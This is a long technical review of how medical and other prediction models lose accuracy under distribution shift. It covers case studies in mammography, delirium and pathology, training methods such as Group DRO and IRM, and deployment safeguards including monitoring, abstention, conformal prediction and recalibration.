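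The American results would have been a poor basis for choosing a model to use in India. ResNet-50's AUROC was 0.020 higher than Mammo-CLIP's on the American images, but in India Mammo-CLIP reached 0.644, almost 0.10 higher than ResNet-50. The team trained each model with three random seeds, and for some combinations of model and country, the comparison with ResNet-50 varied substantially between seeds. Pretraining on mammograms seems to have helped somewhat abroad, but far too little to offset the drop in performance.

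Mammo-CLIP's calibration also worsened on the Chinese images, where its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 40 percentage points on average. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. Choosing the constant using the American images reduced the error only to 35 points, and Gabbualoy and colleagues conclude that a hospital needs labelled images of its own.

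The study probably overstates the loss that a hospital should expect from a commercial product, because all the training images came from a single collection. The team also chose the best version of each model using the same 714 images on which they reported its American score, which somewhat inflated that score. They cite a review of 89 radiology studies in which the median fall in AUROC on outside data was only about 0.03, although specificity fell by as much as 24 percentage points. Another mammography model, from New York University, had an AUROC of 0.83 at first and 0.76 in Australia.

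### Surgical hypothermia

Models that use ordinary patient records can also lose accuracy in new hospitals. Some of these models predict which surgical patients will develop hypothermia, a body temperature below 36 °C that raises the risk of bleeding and infection. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 28 studies and 60,796 patients in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The pooled C-index, which equals the AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome, was 0.84 on the training data, 0.84 in internal validation and 0.76 in external validation. Specificity in external validation ranged from 58% to 75%.

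The results fit better with models that learned real patterns which held only in their own hospitals than with overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data. Yesil attributes the drop to overfitting, but overfitted models should also have done worse in internal validation, and on average these models did not. The comparison is rough, because presumably only some of the 28 studies reported external results.

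Another flaw would make some of these models misleading even in their own hospitals. Many used information from during the operation to predict something that happens during the same operation. One common input was the operation's total length, which is available in old records but not to an anaesthetist deciding beforehand whether to warm a patient. Almost none of the studies formally assessed calibration.

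### Delirium

Delirium is a sudden state of confusion that often affects older people in hospital. Models that predict it are rarely tested on outside data. *The Predictive Value of Machine Learning for Postoperative Delirium in Cardiac Surgery* (2026) pooled validation results for 20 models, but only one result came from external validation. That model's C-index was 0.750, compared with an average of 0.791 for the 11 models validated on a random split of a single dataset. One result with a 95% interval from 0.667 to 0.833 isn't enough to show whether such models usually perform worse elsewhere. A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* (2026), describes a clearer drop for one intensive care model, whose AUROC fell from about 0.85 on its own data to between 0.74 and 0.78 on an outside dataset.

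A delirium model from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York held up much better at a second hospital, Mount Sinai Morningside. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* that ran the model there in daily practice without retraining it. The model combines several kinds of patient data, including the text of clinical notes. The study covered 33,095 admissions across both hospitals, all of people aged 60 or over outside intensive care. The AUROC was 0.94 at the first hospital and 0.91 at the second, where patients were older and differed in race, dementia rates and length of stay.

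The share of correct alarms was higher at the second hospital, at 25.9% against 19.4%, though about three in four alarms were still false. Its patients were older, so delirium was probably more common among them, which would raise this share as in the example of label shift. The monthly rate at which staff detected delirium rose from 9.23% to 19.59% after they began using the model, but the patients in the two periods differed in age, and the study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications.

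This is good evidence that a model can still work when moved to another hospital, though the change here was fairly small. The two hospitals belong to the same health system and may well share record software and note-writing practices. The model's own alarms may also have affected the labels. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (2025), which appears to describe the same model at the first hospital, explains that staff repeatedly screened the patients at higher risk. Those patients had more chances to receive a diagnosis, so some delirium among patients with low scores may have gone unrecorded. This would make the model look more accurate at both hospitals.

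A model that extracts facts from text performed almost as well on records from another country. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* fine-tuned an open language model, Mistral-24B, to identify other illnesses in the records of sleep-clinic patients in Bern, Switzerland. The researchers then applied it without further training to 250 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a collection of records from a Boston hospital. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.92 in Bern and 0.88 in Boston. The drop may have been small because the words that record a diagnosis of diabetes mean much the same in both places, whereas a patient's chance of developing delirium depends on how the hospital treats them.

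### Stress tests of general-purpose models

The largest language models have trained on so much text that it is hard to find data that are new to them, so researchers often alter an existing test. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness*, using multiple-choice questions about medical images from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the work in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, and a post by the cardiologist Eric Topol (2026) lists Claude 3.5 among the models tested. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

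When Gu and colleagues removed the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the first journal's questions but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the second's. Many of the questions evidently did not require the image. The team selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. GPT-5 answered 66.3% of them correctly with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Without the image, GPT-4o usually declined to answer, as a doctor would want, and so scored only 3.4%.

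The models were instructed to reply only with one of the options, so they could reasonably score above 20% without the image by choosing common diseases. But another experiment suggests that they were doing something else. Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. If GPT-5 had been choosing the likely disease, this should have made the questions easier. Its accuracy rose to 90.9% with the image but fell to 20% without it, so its earlier advantage without the image must have depended on the original options. These published questions may have been in its training data, or the wrong options may have hinted at the right one.

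The team also swapped the images in 40 questions for ones that supported a different option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate particular images with particular answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. Reordering the options had a much smaller effect, lowering GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points without the image and raising it by 4.6 with it. With only 175 questions, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

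Altered tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues gave OpenAI's health chatbot 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended care that was not urgent enough. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera object that the test made the chatbot choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions, whereas real users write freely and can answer its questions. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 17 scenarios, comparing an exam format with messages like those a patient might write, and concluded that the exam format caused the failures.

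Their objection is about distribution shift, since an exam question differs from a worried person's message. It does not vindicate ChatGPT Health, because they tested other models, and on only part of the original set of cases. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a review of such tests, warns more generally that the test data often differ from routine clinical records in structure and completeness. Reordering the answer options is perhaps the clearest example of a test that doesn't reflect clinical practice, because real patients' cases don't include answer options.

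## Training methods meant to withstand change

Developers used the standard training method, empirical risk minimisation, for the X-ray and mammogram models that failed in new hospitals. This method minimises the average loss on past cases and assumes that they are a fair sample of future ones. One response to distribution shift is therefore to change what training minimises. Some methods give extra weight to cases that resemble future ones. Others reduce the loss for the group on which the model does worst, or look for features whose relation to the label is the same everywhere. All of them require some advance knowledge of how the data will change.

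### Reweighting the training cases

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 labelled eye photographs, 10% of them blurred, and wants to train a model for a second clinic where half are blurred. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each training case by

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where p_old(x) is how common the input x is in the training data and p_new(x) is how common it is at the new site. Training then minimises

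(1/n) × [w(x₁) × loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + w(xₙ) × loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Each blurred photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each sharp one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The 100 blurred photographs now count for as much in total as the 900 sharp ones, which matches the even split in the second clinic.

Real inputs rarely fall into two distinct types, so developers often estimate the ratio by training another model to tell old inputs from new ones. If that model was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input an 80% chance of being new, the input's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

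Reweighting requires inputs from the new site but no labels. It assumes that a given input carries the same risk in both places, so it can correct for covariate shift but not for concept shift. It also can't make up for cases missing from the training data. If the first clinic had no blurred photographs, the method has none to weight more heavily.

Even when the assumptions hold, uneven weights make the data less informative. A common estimate of the effective number of cases is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the eye photographs this is 360, so the 1,000 weighted photographs provide roughly as much information as 360 from the second clinic.

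### Protecting the worst group

Worst-group training needs no data from the new site. Developers divide the training cases into groups, such as hospitals, and look for the model f that minimises

max [R₁(f), R₂(f), …, R_m(f)]

where R₁(f) is the model's average loss in group 1, and so on for all m groups. The best-known version, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), repeatedly raises the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

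Suppose 90% of the training cases come from hospital 1 and the rest from hospital 2. Model A is wrong on 5% of cases at hospital 1 and 30% at hospital 2, so its average error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.5%. Model B is wrong on 8% and 12%, for an average of 8.4%. Ordinary training selects model A because its average is lower, while worst-group training selects model B because its worst error rate is 12% instead of 30%.

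Which model is better depends on where future patients come from. Model B makes three more errors than model A for every 100 patients at hospital 1, but its average error rate is lower if more than one in seven patients come from hospital 2. For any mix of patients like those in the training data, model B's error rate can't exceed 12%, whereas model A's could reach 30%.

This guarantee doesn't cover a third hospital whose patients or scanners differ from those of the first two. Developers also need to know which group each training case belongs to, and to choose groups that capture the differences that matter. If they group X-rays by hospital when the important difference is between portable and fixed machines, a model could do well on average at every hospital and still fail on portable images. The method can also go wrong if many of hospital 2's labels are incorrect, because training will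 concentrate on errors that no model can remove.

### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

Invariance methods are meant to produce models that work in places that contributed no training data. In the example of the portable X-ray machine, the machine's mark on the image predicts pneumonia at only one of the two hospitals, while a shadow on the lungs predicts it at both. A model limited to features with the same relation to pneumonia at both hospitals would have to ignore the mark, so it might also work at a third hospital.

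Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the model into a part φ that turns the input into features and a part f that turns the features into a prediction. It minimises

R₁(f∘φ) + R₂(f∘φ) + … + R_m(f∘φ)

on the condition that the same f is the best possible one in every environment, which here means every hospital. The notation f∘φ means applying φ and then f. If φ kept the mark, the best f would use it at one hospital and ignore it at the other, so no single f could meet the condition.

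V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) replaces the condition with a penalty for unequal losses:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_m + β × variance(R₁, R₂, …, R_m)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This can reward a model for being equally bad everywhere. With error rates as the losses, model B scores 0.20 + β × 0.0004. A model that errs on 13% of cases at both hospitals scores 0.26 and has no penalty. If β is above 150, V-REx prefers that model, although model B is more accurate at each hospital.

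Invariance methods require each case to be labelled with the environment it came from, and the training environments must differ in the ways that future ones will. If both training hospitals used portable machines for their sickest patients, the machines' mark would look as reliable a sign of illness as the shadow. The methods also assume that some invariant relation exists and is strong enough to be useful. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) cites work from 2020 showing cases where these methods fail.

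### Ordinary training is hard to beat

In 2021, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many of these methods under the same conditions. In their tests, carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the prominent alternatives on several benchmarks, according to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026). *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) notes similar patterns on WILDS, a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts. Combining several models has worked better, and *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that it often improves accuracy substantially.

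The special methods have extra settings, such as β, and tuning them can make these comparisons unfair. A researcher who chooses the value that works best at the new site has used labels from that site, which the method was supposed to do without.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in tables of personal data. They trained models to predict outcomes such as hospital readmission, diabetes and receipt of food stamps, then tested them on people from the training sources and from new ones, such as other states. The average accuracies were as follows.

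| Method | Familiar sources | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, ordinary training | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 59.7% | 63.1% |

On data from new sources, Group DRO's accuracy fell by about 6 points and the ordinary neural network's fell by about 10, but the ordinary network was still slightly more accurate. V-REx lost no accuracy, but only because it was so inaccurate to begin with. These figures are averages over five random choices of settings, so they probably understate how well the methods that depend most on tuning would do if tuned carefully.

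This may be partly because a flexible model needs little correction for covariate shift. If it has enough data to learn the right probabilities for both blurred and sharp photographs, changing the weight of each kind in training makes little difference. Reddy and colleagues cite a related theoretical result that, under covariate shift, ordinary maximum-likelihood training has the best possible worst-case performance if the model can represent the true relation.

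### Hidden causes

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of ordinary training on real data to hidden confounding. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor U that affects both the inputs X and the outcome Y. The probability of the outcome for people with given inputs is an average over the values of this factor:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, U = u) × P(U = u | X)

where the sum runs over all values u. Even if P(Y | X, U) is the same everywhere, P(Y | X) changes when the hidden factor becomes more or less common. A relation that would hold everywhere does exist, but it involves a quantity nobody recorded, so an invariance method can't find it.

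For example, suppose that 20% of low-income households receive food stamps in counties with steady employment, and 60% do in counties where a large employer has closed. The data include income but not the closures. In the training states, a quarter of low-income households live in the hard-hit counties, so a model would learn a probability of 30% for low-income households. In a new state where three-quarters of them live in such counties, the true figure is 50%. The model's estimate is then 20 percentage points too low, even though income has the same meaning in both places.

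Adding an input that doesn't cause the outcome can reduce this error by helping to reveal the hidden factor. Falling house prices, for example, don't entitle anyone to food stamps. Suppose that local prices are falling for 90% of the low-income households in hard-hit counties and 10% of those elsewhere. A model trained with this information would predict 50% where prices are falling and 21% where they are not. The true figures in the new state are 59% and 30%, so the error shrinks from 20 points to about 9.

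Reddy and colleagues also demonstrated the problem with artificial data in which the outcome rose with the input within every environment. Linear regression on the pooled data predicted a falling outcome as the input rose, and IRM, V-REx and Group DRO gave similar results. Giving the regression summary statistics for each environment, such as the input's average there, corrected the direction of the relation. They conclude that models should learn relations specific to each environment instead of relying only on invariant ones. One method trains a separate expert model for each value of the hidden factor, but it assumes that the new environment contains only values already present in training.

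The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that it applies to the real datasets is weaker. Reddy and colleagues infer hidden confounding because both the inputs and their relation to the outcome differ between sources. Separate causes, such as an older population and an unrelated change in the law, could produce the same pattern. Their estimates of concept shift are also hard to accept. Seven of the eight are close to 2, but mutual information, the measure they use, cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome.

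### All inputs or only the causes

An earlier study by Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt gives more direct evidence for using every available input. Reddy and colleagues report that, across its 16 datasets, models using all inputs did better on both familiar and new sources than models restricted to inputs that cause the outcome.

Reddy and colleagues' own results suggest that most of this advantage comes from inputs that may well be causes. XGBoost's accuracy on new sources was 69.9% with a conservative list of causes, 76.7% when inputs that are arguably causes were added, and 77.0% with all inputs. Adding the remaining inputs made little difference to the neural network either, lowering its accuracy from 73.8% to 73.3%. The conservative list evidently leaves out much useful information.

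Shortcuts remain risky despite these results. House prices help only as long as they stay correlated with the hidden factor, and a mark showing that an X-ray came from a portable machine stops being useful as soon as staff use the machine differently. The comparisons also measure accuracy against the recorded label, so they don't measure the harm that extra inputs can do when that label is a proxy.

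### Hospital signatures in pathology models

A foundation model pretrained on unlabelled slides from many hospitals might learn to ignore differences between the hospitals without a training objective designed for that purpose. Pathology is a demanding test of this idea because each laboratory slices, stains and scans tissue in its own way, which slightly changes the images. Foundation models turn small patches of these images into features, which developers use to detect cancer or predict mutations.

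In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten such models on 2,000 patches from five medical centres and five cancer types. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre. A simple classifier using the features of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with 83.0%.

The centre a patch came from also contributed to mistakes. When a classifier that compares each patch with its nearest neighbours confused breast and colon cancer, the neighbours behind the error came disproportionately from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours shared the patch's centre, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

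Jonah Kömen and colleagues then tested 20 models on PathoROB, a benchmark with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy, and all 20 models had robustness deficits. In one case, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. The team included researchers from Aignostics, a company that uses PathoROB to demonstrate the robustness of its own foundation model.

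### Two versions of the robustness index

Both studies summarise each model with a robustness index, but they define it differently. De Jong and colleagues take the 50 patches with the most similar features to each patch and calculate

index = neighbours of the same biological class / neighbours from the same centre

adding up the counts over all patches. The index has no upper limit, and a value above 1 means that biology shapes the features more than the centre does. Virchow2 scored 1.2, and the other nine models scored below 1.

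PathoROB's index leaves out neighbours that match the patch on both class and centre or on neither:

index = SO / (SO + OS)

Here SO is the number of neighbours with the same class but a different centre, and OS is the number with a different class but the same centre. This version runs from 0 to 1. Suppose 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours share both its class and its centre, 10 share only its class, 5 share only its centre and 5 share neither. The 2025 index would be 40/35, or 1.14, while PathoROB's would be 10/15, or 0.67. Virchow2's score of 1.2 therefore can't be compared with any PathoROB score. All index values below are on PathoROB's scale.

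*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the models Kömen and colleagues tested had robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877. Robustness correlated with the amount of training data (0.692). BIFOLD adds that larger models trained on more diverse data did better, as did models that combined images with text reports. These factors tend to occur together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data diversity.

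*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, provides more direct evidence for using varied training data. Several foundation models performed well across different stains and scanners, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

### Fine-tuning against stains and scanners

Further training aimed at these differences has produced larger gains. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the mean robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Every model improved, but not equally. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81, while the original Phikon rose only from 0.48 to 0.63. Fine-tuning used no slides from the five hospitals in one of the test collections, so the gain there can't come from familiarity with their slides.

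Filiot and colleagues work at Waiv, a company that makes such models. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that they released two of the fine-tuned models but had not explained the method by September 2026. Other researchers can test those two models but can't repeat the fine-tuning.

The latter paper introduces SPECTRA, an open method that uses a public collection of tissue images. Researchers stained adjacent slices of the same tissue in 13 ways and scanned each slice on seven scanners, so each of 16,278 locations appears in 91 versions. Given a patch from one version, the model learns to pick out the same location from 900 patches in another. All 900 have the same stain and scanner, so the model can find the match only from the tissue. The method needs no diagnoses, and it trains additions to the model that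 make up less than 5% of its parameters.

SPECTRA raised the robustness index of all seven models tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. The average AUROC over 38 cancer classification tasks also rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038. The index gains are somewhat inflated because the developers used the same index to choose which training checkpoint to keep, but the AUROC gains are not inflated in this way.

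Average calibration worsened for four of the seven models. Scores on one task built from TCGA, a large American archive of cancer slides, fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. Each site code in TCGA belongs to a single type of cancer, so a model can get the answer by recognising where a slide came from. The scores may have fallen because the models stopped using this shortcut or because fine-tuning erased useful information about the tissue, and the experiments can't distinguish between the two.

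In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small addition to a foundation model on heavily altered images. They then found fewer signs of the source dataset in the model's features.

Developers can also leave the foundation model unchanged and add a robustness term to the loss of the diagnostic model built on it, as *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) proposes. They must do this for every task, whereas one fine-tuned foundation model can serve many. An earlier method of this kind, ScanGen, was tested only on predicting a single mutation in 323 lung-cancer specimens.

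### What a higher index means in practice

Accuracy has improved much less than the index has. Filiot and colleagues reported that the average score on 63 tasks using whole slides rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100. They acknowledge that the index doesn't directly measure how well a diagnostic model performs in a new laboratory.

The index also has technical flaws. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) show in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that it silently ignores any patch with no SO or OS neighbours nearby. On one set of lymph-node images, only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to a model's score, and the share differed between models. Their alternative gives every patch a margin:

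margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

where d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same class but another centre, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest with another class but the same centre. A positive margin means that biology outweighs the centre for that patch. The developers of *Nanopath* (2026), an open testing framework, have replaced the index with this margin.

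On the lymph-node images, the share of patches without a positive margin ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L. Even the models that did well on average had some patches where the centre outweighed biology. But the two measures ranked the 20 models in almost the same order, so the broad comparisons hold despite the flaws.

Grisi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on data in which the centre predicted the diagnosis more and more strongly. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 in tests on familiar centres and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones. PathoROB's index predicted the losses on familiar centres about as well. These results are good evidence that both measures capture susceptibility to shortcuts, although a model can also fail at a new hospital for other reasons.

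Ebbert and Della Corte used seven foundation models to grade prostate tissue on nine slides, each from a different patient but all from the same medical centre. Accuracy was between 72% and 80% when training and test patches came from the same slide, but fell by 20 to 27 percentage points when the test patches came from a new slide. Virchow2, which had the best score on the 2025 index, tied for the lowest accuracy on new slides, at 47%.

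Differences between hospitals can't explain this drop. Some of it is expected because patches from one slide show the same patient's tissue. Nine slides are also too few to rank the models reliably. But the result suggests that a model that is robust to one source of variation, such as the hospital, is not necessarily robust to another, such as differences between patients.

### Changes that training cannot anticipate

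The evidence is strongest for training models to withstand a specific change that developers can identify and reproduce. SPECTRA used 91 versions of the same tissue, and its gains extended to stains and scanners that were not in its training data. More varied training data seem to help with the kinds of variation they include, but how much is uncertain. General objectives such as IRM are meant to identify, from a few environments, the relations that will hold in all others, but they have rarely beaten well-tuned ordinary training on real shifts.

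No training objective can supply information that the training data lack. In the earlier example, a new drug halves a 30% risk of death. Before the drug arrives, the training data are the same whether or not patients will soon be taking it, so the model must give the same prediction in both cases. A prediction of 30% would be right without the drug and 15 percentage points too high with it. The best compromise, 22.5%, would be wrong by 7.5 points either way.

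Worst-group training could find that compromise only if someone had already thought of the drug and estimated its effect. Wider training data would not help unless they included patients who had taken the drug.

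## Detecting change, withholding predictions and retesting on site

Training cannot prepare a model for a change that nobody foresaw, but an institution using the model can watch for changes, withhold the predictions most likely to be wrong and test the model on its own cases. These safeguards differ mainly in how many new labels they need.

### Monitoring without labels

A hospital has its model's inputs and scores as soon as each patient arrives, but the labels may take months. In the meantime, it can easily compare this month's patients with the training data, for example by average age or the share with high scores. However, this comparison doesn't measure the model's accuracy, which can fall even if the inputs stay the same and may not fall when they change.

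Suppose an eye clinic opens on Saturdays for people who work during the week, and its patients' average age falls from 68 to 59. A monitor that tracks age will raise an alarm. But if the model is correct for 93% of patients at every age, its accuracy hasn't changed, so the alarm is false. Large samples make false alarms more likely. Among 100,000 photographs, a rise in the blurred share from 10% to 10.3% is more than three standard errors, but in the earlier example it would lower accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

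Suppose a lender's applicants report the same incomes, jobs and debts as last year, but rising rents have doubled their default rate from 4% to 8%. The model gives them the same scores as before, so the monitor raises no alarm, although the model now predicts half the true risk. No monitor that uses only unlabelled data could detect the change, because those data look exactly as they would if the default rate had stayed at 4%.

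Methods that estimate accuracy without labels must therefore assume that this kind of change has not happened. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) assumes no concept shift near the training data. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Models that fit the same training data equally well tend to disagree about inputs where those data give little guidance. The method worked on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital records, with few false alarms when the shift was harmless. But several models trained on last year's loans would probably all still predict a default rate of 4%, so comparing them would not reveal the change.

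When scores change, a monitor can help to find the reason. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides a change in a model's average prediction among changes in the mix of cases. In one example, the share of breast samples that a model predicted to be cancerous fell by 25.3 percentage points after January 1989. Most of the fall came from an increase in samples whose cells looked normal in one respect, but only labels could show whether the lower scores were correct.

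### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Abstention means withholding a prediction and passing the case to a person. The usual rule is to abstain when the model's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any answer, is below a threshold. If a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong, a hospital can sort the scans by confidence and count how many of the 100 errors would remain if the model handled only the scans with the highest confidence.

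| Share of scans the model handles | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| 90% | 45 of 900 | 5% |
| 80% | 24 of 800 | 3% |
| 50% | 5 of 500 | 1% |

A risk–coverage curve plots these error rates against the share of cases the model handles. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its correctness, the curve would be flat at 10%, and abstention would create work for doctors without making the remaining predictions safer.

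Withholding the least confident predictions sometimes lowers the error rate only modestly. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, October 2026) tested Jev and similar models, which choose among options that the user supplies, on five collections of labelled text. Jev misjudged the tone of 25.6% of sentences from financial news, and withholding roughly the least confident fifth of its answers lowered the error rate only to 20.5%. On posts that might contain hate speech, Jev assigned a confidence of at least 90% to 45.5% of its answers, but only 67.4% of those answers were correct.

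Confidence can be even more misleading on unfamiliar inputs, because it measures how likely each available answer is relative to the others, not how familiar the case is. A model trained only to distinguish harmless moles from melanomas must divide 100% between them even when the photograph shows a rash. Extreme inputs can also produce extreme probabilities. If a model doubles the odds of disease for each extra unit in a blood test, a patient ten units above the 50% point gets a probability of 99.9%, even if no patient in the training data had a result near that high.

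Iqbal and colleagues found something similar when an earlier step had removed the correct answer from the options. The general-purpose language models still had confidences of 70% to 84%, compared with 42% to 51% for DeBERTa, a smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Developers can add a separate check that rejects inputs unlike the training data, such as a wrist X-ray sent to a model for chest X-rays. But they need examples of unsuitable inputs to test the check, so it may miss kinds that nobody thought of.

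A shift can also change how much work abstention creates. Iqbal and colleagues describe a bank whose model passes uncertain messages to staff. After a service outage, complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten. If the model passes on 10% of ordinary messages and 50% of complaints, staff at their busiest must read 26% of all messages instead of the usual 14%.

### Conformal prediction

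Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, gives a set of answers instead of a single one. The user chooses the coverage, the probability that the set contains the correct answer.

Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage and has 99 labelled cases that were not used in training. For each of these calibration cases, it calculates a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. It uses the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. For a new patient, the prediction set includes every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than the cutoff.

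If the cutoff is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A patient with probabilities of 50% for a heart attack, 30% for inflammation around the heart, 12% for a strained muscle and 8% for heartburn would get a set containing the first two. The hospital might let the model handle patients with a single diagnosis in their set and send the others to a doctor. For n calibration cases and a coverage of 1 − α, the cutoff is the kth smallest score, where

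k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The guarantee requires the new patient and the calibration patients to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cutoff, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. The guarantee holds for any model, but a poor model will produce larger sets.

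The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over patients. With 99 calibration cases, the coverage at a particular hospital has a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over groups of patients. If 900 patients from one group have 93% coverage and 100 from another have 63%, overall coverage is exactly 90%. A hospital can calculate a separate cutoff for each group, but each group then needs its own calibration cases. With fewer than nine cases, the rank given by the formula is higher than the number of scores, so 90% coverage can be guaranteed only by including every possible answer.

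Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because new patients are no longer exchangeable with the calibration patients. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced a correction for covariate shift that reweights the calibration cases, much as training cases can be reweighted. The cutoff becomes the lowest score for which the calibration cases at or below it carry at least 90% of the total weight. That total includes the new patient's weight.

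Suppose the calibration set has 90 sharp photographs weighted 0.56 each and nine blurred ones weighted 5 each. If the new photograph is also blurred, it adds 5, bringing the total weight to about 100. At most one blurred calibration photograph can then be above the cutoff, so a few unusual photographs can make the sets much larger. Like reweighted training, the correction fails if the relation between input and outcome changes, so the lender whose default rate doubled would still get sets with the wrong coverage.

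### Retesting and recalibration

Detecting a change in that relation requires new labels. A hospital can collect them in a silent trial, in which the model scores local patients but staff do not see the scores. The hospital then compares the scores with the patients' actual outcomes. For a rare disease, a precise estimate of sensitivity may require hundreds of positive cases.

If the model ranks local patients well but its probabilities are wrong, the hospital can recalibrate it without retraining. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, to local cases:

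new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The number a raises or lowers all the predictions, and a value of b between 0 and 1 makes them less extreme. For example, if b is 1 and a is −0.69, all the odds halve, so a prediction of 50% becomes 33%. Recalibration fits only these two numbers, so it needs far fewer labels than retraining. But as long as b is positive, it leaves the AUROC unchanged, so it could not have fixed the mammogram models whose AUROCs fell to about 0.55 abroad.

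Iqbal and colleagues compared recalibration with and without labels under label shift, which they simulated by resampling test cases to change how common each answer was. The label-free method starts with a guess at how common each answer is, adjusts the model's probabilities to match, and averages the adjusted probabilities to get a better guess. It repeats the last two steps until the guess stops changing. On the hate-speech posts, this reduced the average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy only from 27.1 to 25.4 percentage points. A method that also used 1,921 labelled posts reduced it to 7.1 points, mostly by correcting miscalibration that Jev already had before the shift.

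On average, moderate shifts had little effect on abstention. With a threshold chosen to accept 80% of cases, Jev's error rate on financial news rose from 20.5% to 20.9%. But some failures were severe, and one simulated shift raised the error rate on the hate-speech posts by 22 points. Iqbal and colleagues recommend rechecking thresholds on the cases a model receives in use.

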